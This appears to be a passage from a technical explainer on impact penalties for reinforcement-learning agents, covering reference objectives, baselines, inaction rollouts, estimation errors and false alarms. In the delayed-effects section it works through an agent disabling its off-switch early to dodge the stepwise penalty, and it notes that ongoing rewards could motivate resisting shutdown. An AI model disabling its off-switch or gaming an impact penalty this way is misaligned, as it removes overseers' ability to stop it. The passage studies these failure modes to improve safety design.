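Spectral features can miss something important, as the exploration policy in Taxi shows. They favour patterns that explain much of the variation in the exploration data, and a rare event explains very little of it, however much the event matters. An encoder trained to reconstruct screens, as in SafeLife, probably has a similar bias toward whatever takes up much of the screen. The table compares these choices with random rewards and objectives based on what people value.

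| Source of the objectives | What the designer needs | Changes they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random rewards for every state | A way to learn values for rewards with no pattern | Permanent losses that leave many equally good options |
| An encoder trained on screens | Recorded screens | Damage to things that take up little of the screen |
| Leading spectral features | Data from an exploration policy | Damage in places the policy rarely visits, and small local differences |
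| Guesses about what people value | Knowledge of the world and its users | Damage to anything the guesses leave out |

A reference objective that is relevant to the agent's current task won't necessarily reduce side effects. In SafeLife, using the task reward as the reference objective did not reduce them. For language-model agents, a designer can also replace value functions with arbitrary scores, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

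A designer could combine guesses with random objectives, but this saves little work if the guesses are incomplete. Suppose the designer lists 900 of the 1,000 vases and covers them with 45 chosen objectives. Random objectives, each picking 20 vases from the whole building, must cover the other 100. A 99% chance of covering them all still takes 916 random objectives, compared with 1,146 for the whole building. If the list misses only one vase, it takes 459. The number falls slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of vases left to cover.

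Improving the distribution from which objectives are drawn helps more. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which future tasks are likely. Suppose the feedback indicates that people want 100 of the vases kept intact. If each objective protects 20 of those 100, chosen at random, then 42 objectives have a 99% chance of covering them all. But none of the 42 would protect a vase that the feedback had wrongly left out.

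## Consequential changes that extra objectives do not reveal

Adding objectives makes it less likely that a random set will leave something unprotected. In the building with 1,000 vases, where each random objective protects about half of them, going from five objectives to 17 reduces the average number left unprotected from about 31 to less than 0.01. But extra objectives cannot correct an error that they all share. If every value depends on the same agent, sensors, comparison or training data, a flaw in any of these affects the added objectives as much as the original ones.

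### Harm to others

An optimal value measures what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose a robot locks a door and keeps the only key, leaving a person outside. The robot can unlock the door in one step, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound for reversible changes limits the change in each of its optimal values to 1, which is 1% of the range when γ = 0.99. The limit applies even to an objective that gives a reward of 1 for every step the door is unlocked. Adding more objectives therefore does not reveal the effect on the person, who can't open the door and may lose everything they wanted to do inside.

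The penalty does respond to some harm to people. In the Damage gridworld, bumping into the person removes them from the grid, so the agent can no longer reach any state that contains them. But the penalty is small when the agent could easily undo the harm and the victim could not.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, pointed out that AUP, relative reachability and the future-task method all consider only the agent's own abilities. They instead reward the agent for what others can expect to achieve once it has finished. When action a takes the agent from state s to a final state s′, its reward is

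α₁r(s, a, s′) + γα₂ Σ P(V)V(s′).

Here r is the task reward, the sum runs over value functions V that others might have, and P(V) is the probability of V. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others. Before the final state, only the first term applies.

They tested the idea in a grid where two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. In one version, both agents work at the same time and the first also receives α₂ times the second agent's reward at each step. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, to −33, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers the first agent's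 score by another 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8. AUP alone would give the first agent no reason to return the key, because an agent that keeps the key can still use the factory.

An average over other agents can hide a severe loss to one of them, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried scoring only the lowest of the possible values, and giving no credit for raising a value above its initial level. In one example, several agents take turns playing with a doll. When scored on the average, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of them. When scored on the lowest value, it shortens the longest walk to the doll. When improvements earn no credit, it leaves the doll in place, because moving the doll would put it farther from one agent.

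This requires much more information than AUP does. The designer needs a probability distribution over other agents' value functions, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to obtain a realistic one. Their main version assumes that the other agents act only after the first agent has finished. The simultaneous version assumes that the others follow fixed policies and that the designer has a distribution over their reward functions. The rewards also have to be on comparable scales, or an agent whose rewards run into the thousands will outweigh everyone else. The first agent may also put off finishing if that would trigger a low score for its effects on others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that it will finish if future rewards are not discounted, every task reward is negative, and some policy is certain to finish.

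A designer who knows what a person can do but not what they want could combine the two approaches by calculating the person's own optimal values for random objectives. Locking the door would lower the value of every objective whose best plan uses the room. A larger k would improve this measure in the usual way.

### Features missing from the inputs

An objective can respond only to differences that affect its reward, now or later. Turner and colleagues calculated the SafeLife reference rewards from screens shrunk and converted to brightness values, which discards colour. Two screens that differ only in colours of equal brightness therefore have the same reward under every objective of this kind, however many the designer uses.

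A hospital robot with such an input could swap a patient's red pills for green ones of the same brightness without immediately changing any reference reward. Optimal values would change only if the swap led to something the input records, such as the patient collapsing. The learned values would then have to predict the collapse from an image in which the pills look the same.

Suppose every reference reward is a function of an encoder's output. If the agent can produce exactly the same sequences of outputs from two states, every such objective has the same optimal value in both. Widening the encoder helps only if the new outputs record the missing feature, and no encoder can recover information that is missing from the screen.

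The agent's field of view also limits which changes the extra objectives can reveal. The SafeLife agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself. A network that estimates values from the current window alone must give the same estimate for two situations that differ only outside that window. In SafeLife, disturbing one pattern can set off changes that spread for many steps, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that distant effects might not show up in the reference values.

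A designer can check for a missing feature before training any value networks by feeding the encoder pairs of screens that differ in one important respect and comparing the outputs. This works only for features the designer thinks to test.

### Baselines

An impact measure's baseline is the state it uses for comparison. Turner and colleagues observed that each baseline involves a different assumption about when the world is well arranged for the designer's true objective. The assumption is that this is already the case when the agent arrives for a starting-state baseline, and that it becomes the case if the agent never acts for an inaction baseline. AUP's stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would result if the agent skipped only its latest action, which allows for people who keep adjusting the world in response to the agent.

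Krakovna and colleagues compared these baselines using the sushi belt and the belt where the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase. The table shows what an agent with an AUP-style penalty has an incentive to do.

| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Take the sushi away from the person | Rescue the vase and leave it |
| Inaction since the start | Leave the sushi alone | Rescue the vase, then put it back |
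| Stepwise inaction | Leave the sushi alone | Rescue the vase and leave it |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for the loss of the sushi even though the person ate it. With the inaction baseline, as in the Offset gridworld, the agent is penalized for the intact vase until it puts the vase back. Adding objectives would not remove the incentives these penalties create. It would only make the average difference from the wrong baseline state more precise.

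### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline avoids both problems but can miss effects that take time. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Suppose the reference objective pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch at once gives a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step also gives 250, because the Q-value assumes that the agent then acts optimally for this objective and disables the switch on the second step. (The paper puts the difference at 1, but under the reward it defines, both plans collect 1 at every step.)

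If the agent waited until the second step to disable the switch, disabling it would change the value by 249, because doing nothing would then lead to shutdown. The agent can avoid nearly all of this penalty by disabling the switch one step earlier. For any objective with rewards between 0 and 1, disabling the switch one step sooner cannot raise the optimal value by as much as 1, so averaging over more objectives does not restore the penalty.

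The nine-step version of AUP restores the penalty with inaction rollouts, which predict what happens if the agent does nothing for several steps. One rollout starts after the agent's action and the other after a no-op, and the penalty compares their final values. The value is 250 at the end of the first rollout, where the agent is still on, and 0 at the end of the second, where it has shut down.

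Comparing the rollouts at a single moment misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a discounted average over all future steps,

(1 − γ)(V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where V_j is the optimal value after j steps of inaction. Suppose an objective has a value of 10 while the agent can still save a vase and 0 once the vase breaks, and γ = 0.9. If the agent puts the vase on a belt and it breaks two steps later, the average is 0.1 × (10 + 9) = 1.9. If the vase stays off the belt, the average is 10. The penalty therefore registers a change of 8.1, while an immediate comparison would register none.

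Rollouts do not solve every case. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. AUP would even penalize closing the door, because saving the vase is a change relative to doing nothing.

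Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To keep the agent from undoing its own task, they suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that many tasks have no clear point of completion. Ongoing rewards would also give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and if the rewards were large enough, the agent might ignore harm in the states that earn them.

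Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car will crash unless the agent steers, a penalty only for losses relative to doing nothing does not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have done more damage. If the rollouts are long enough to include the crash, AUP penalises the agent for staying on the road. Lindner and colleagues considered the design of a safe baseline for such tasks an open problem. They also criticised rollouts that leave the agent inactive after its action, because an agent that jumps, for example, cannot then prepare to land.

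### Errors in the learned values

Even with the right comparison, the agent uses estimates of optimal values, and errors in these estimates may have a common cause. Suppose an action lowers every objective's value by enough that the absolute value in the penalty makes no difference. If each estimated change has an error with variance σ², and the errors for any two objectives have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error over k objectives is

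σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Using 30 objectives reduces the typical error by 82% if the errors are independent, but by only 28% if the correlation between them is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of objectives can reduce the typical error by more than 29%.

An extreme example is a table of Q-values that starts at 0. An action the agent has never tried still has a Q-value of 0 for every objective, so the penalty treats it as removing all ability to achieve them, even if it is harmless. Adding objectives trained on the same experience doesn't change this. A neural network could make the opposite mistake if nobody broke a machine during training, giving a broken machine much the same value as an intact one, whatever the objective.

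The future-task experiments by Krakovna and colleagues give some evidence of how much estimation errors matter. With exact values, the agent caused no side effects in three worlds. When a single learned system estimated the values for all goals, the agent caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in the world with a vase, 0.22 in the one with a movable box and 0.53 in the one with two boxes and two coins. Both methods sampled the same number of goals, so sample size does not explain the difference.

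However, the comparison was not perfectly controlled. The agents with learned values used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, and the researchers chose their penalty weights by a looser standard for task reward. In the world with coins, these agents also trained for a tenth as many episodes. The experiment also did not measure the correlation between errors for different goals, so it does not show how much of the harm came from shared errors.

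Training separate networks removes one source of shared error, but the SafeLife networks still depended on the same encoder. A designer could make their errors even less correlated by training each network on separately collected experience. In a small environment, the designer could also compare the learned values with exact ones to measure how much the errors coincide.

### Opportunity cost and false alarms

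An objective can also respond to a change that doesn't matter. For example, walking east makes it quicker to reach places in the east and slower to reach places in the west, a trade-off known as opportunity cost. Formally, opportunity cost exists when two states the agent could enter next have different optimal values for some objective. Turner proved that, in a finite world where every outcome is certain, this happens exactly when at least one state offers more than one possible future.

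The proof uses the fact that any list of numbers, one per state, is the optimal value function of some reward function. The agent has a real choice only if some state can lead to at least two different states. In that case, we can pick a list that gives those two states different numbers, and the corresponding reward function makes one choice better than the other.

So ordinary decisions also change optimal values, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a robot boards a train and needs 20 steps to get back to the platform. For an objective that gives a reward of 1 for every step on the platform, with γ = 0.99, boarding lowers the optimal value from 100 to 100 × 0.99^20, or about 82. In the vase building, breaking a vase lowered the value of a chosen objective by only 5, so a threshold low enough to flag the broken vase would also flag boarding the train.

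Whether extra objectives make this worse depends on how the designer combines them. Suppose the rule blocks any action that moves at least one objective past the threshold, and a harmless action has an independent 2% chance of doing this for each objective.

| Number of objectives | Chance of blocking the harmless action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 100 | 87% |

AUP's average does not have this problem, because the expected penalty is the same for any k. But if a harmless action changes optimal values more on average than a harmful one, a larger sample makes the agent more likely to rank them wrongly. For example, losing half the end states changes optimal values less on average than a harmless move does.

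AUP's penalty on gains in ability can also cause false alarms. Turner proved that the average shift for an action is at least as large as the change it causes in the average optimal value, whether that value rises or falls. An agent that repairs a bridge and makes many objectives easier to achieve must therefore incur a substantial expected penalty. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another task. An impact penalty would discourage it from removing the carbon dioxide.

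False alarms may become more common as agents get better at prediction. In a chaotic world, where small disturbances grow into large ones, almost any movement eventually changes the weather. If an agent treats the weather as random, it averages over the possibilities, so moving may make little difference to its Q-values. But an agent that could predict the weather in detail would find that every action leads to a different future. Lindner and colleagues warned that a designer might then find no suitable λ, because any value low enough to let the agent act would also let it cause real damage.

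They also described a chemical plant where an agent must limit the mass of its waste. The penalty treats oxygen and toxic waste alike, so the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces more oxygen. Random reference objectives have a similar weakness, because they measure how much an action changes the agent's options, not whether people would welcome the change. Lindner and colleagues noted that a designer could choose value functions that distinguish good effects from bad, but would then have to specify what people value across all possible states.
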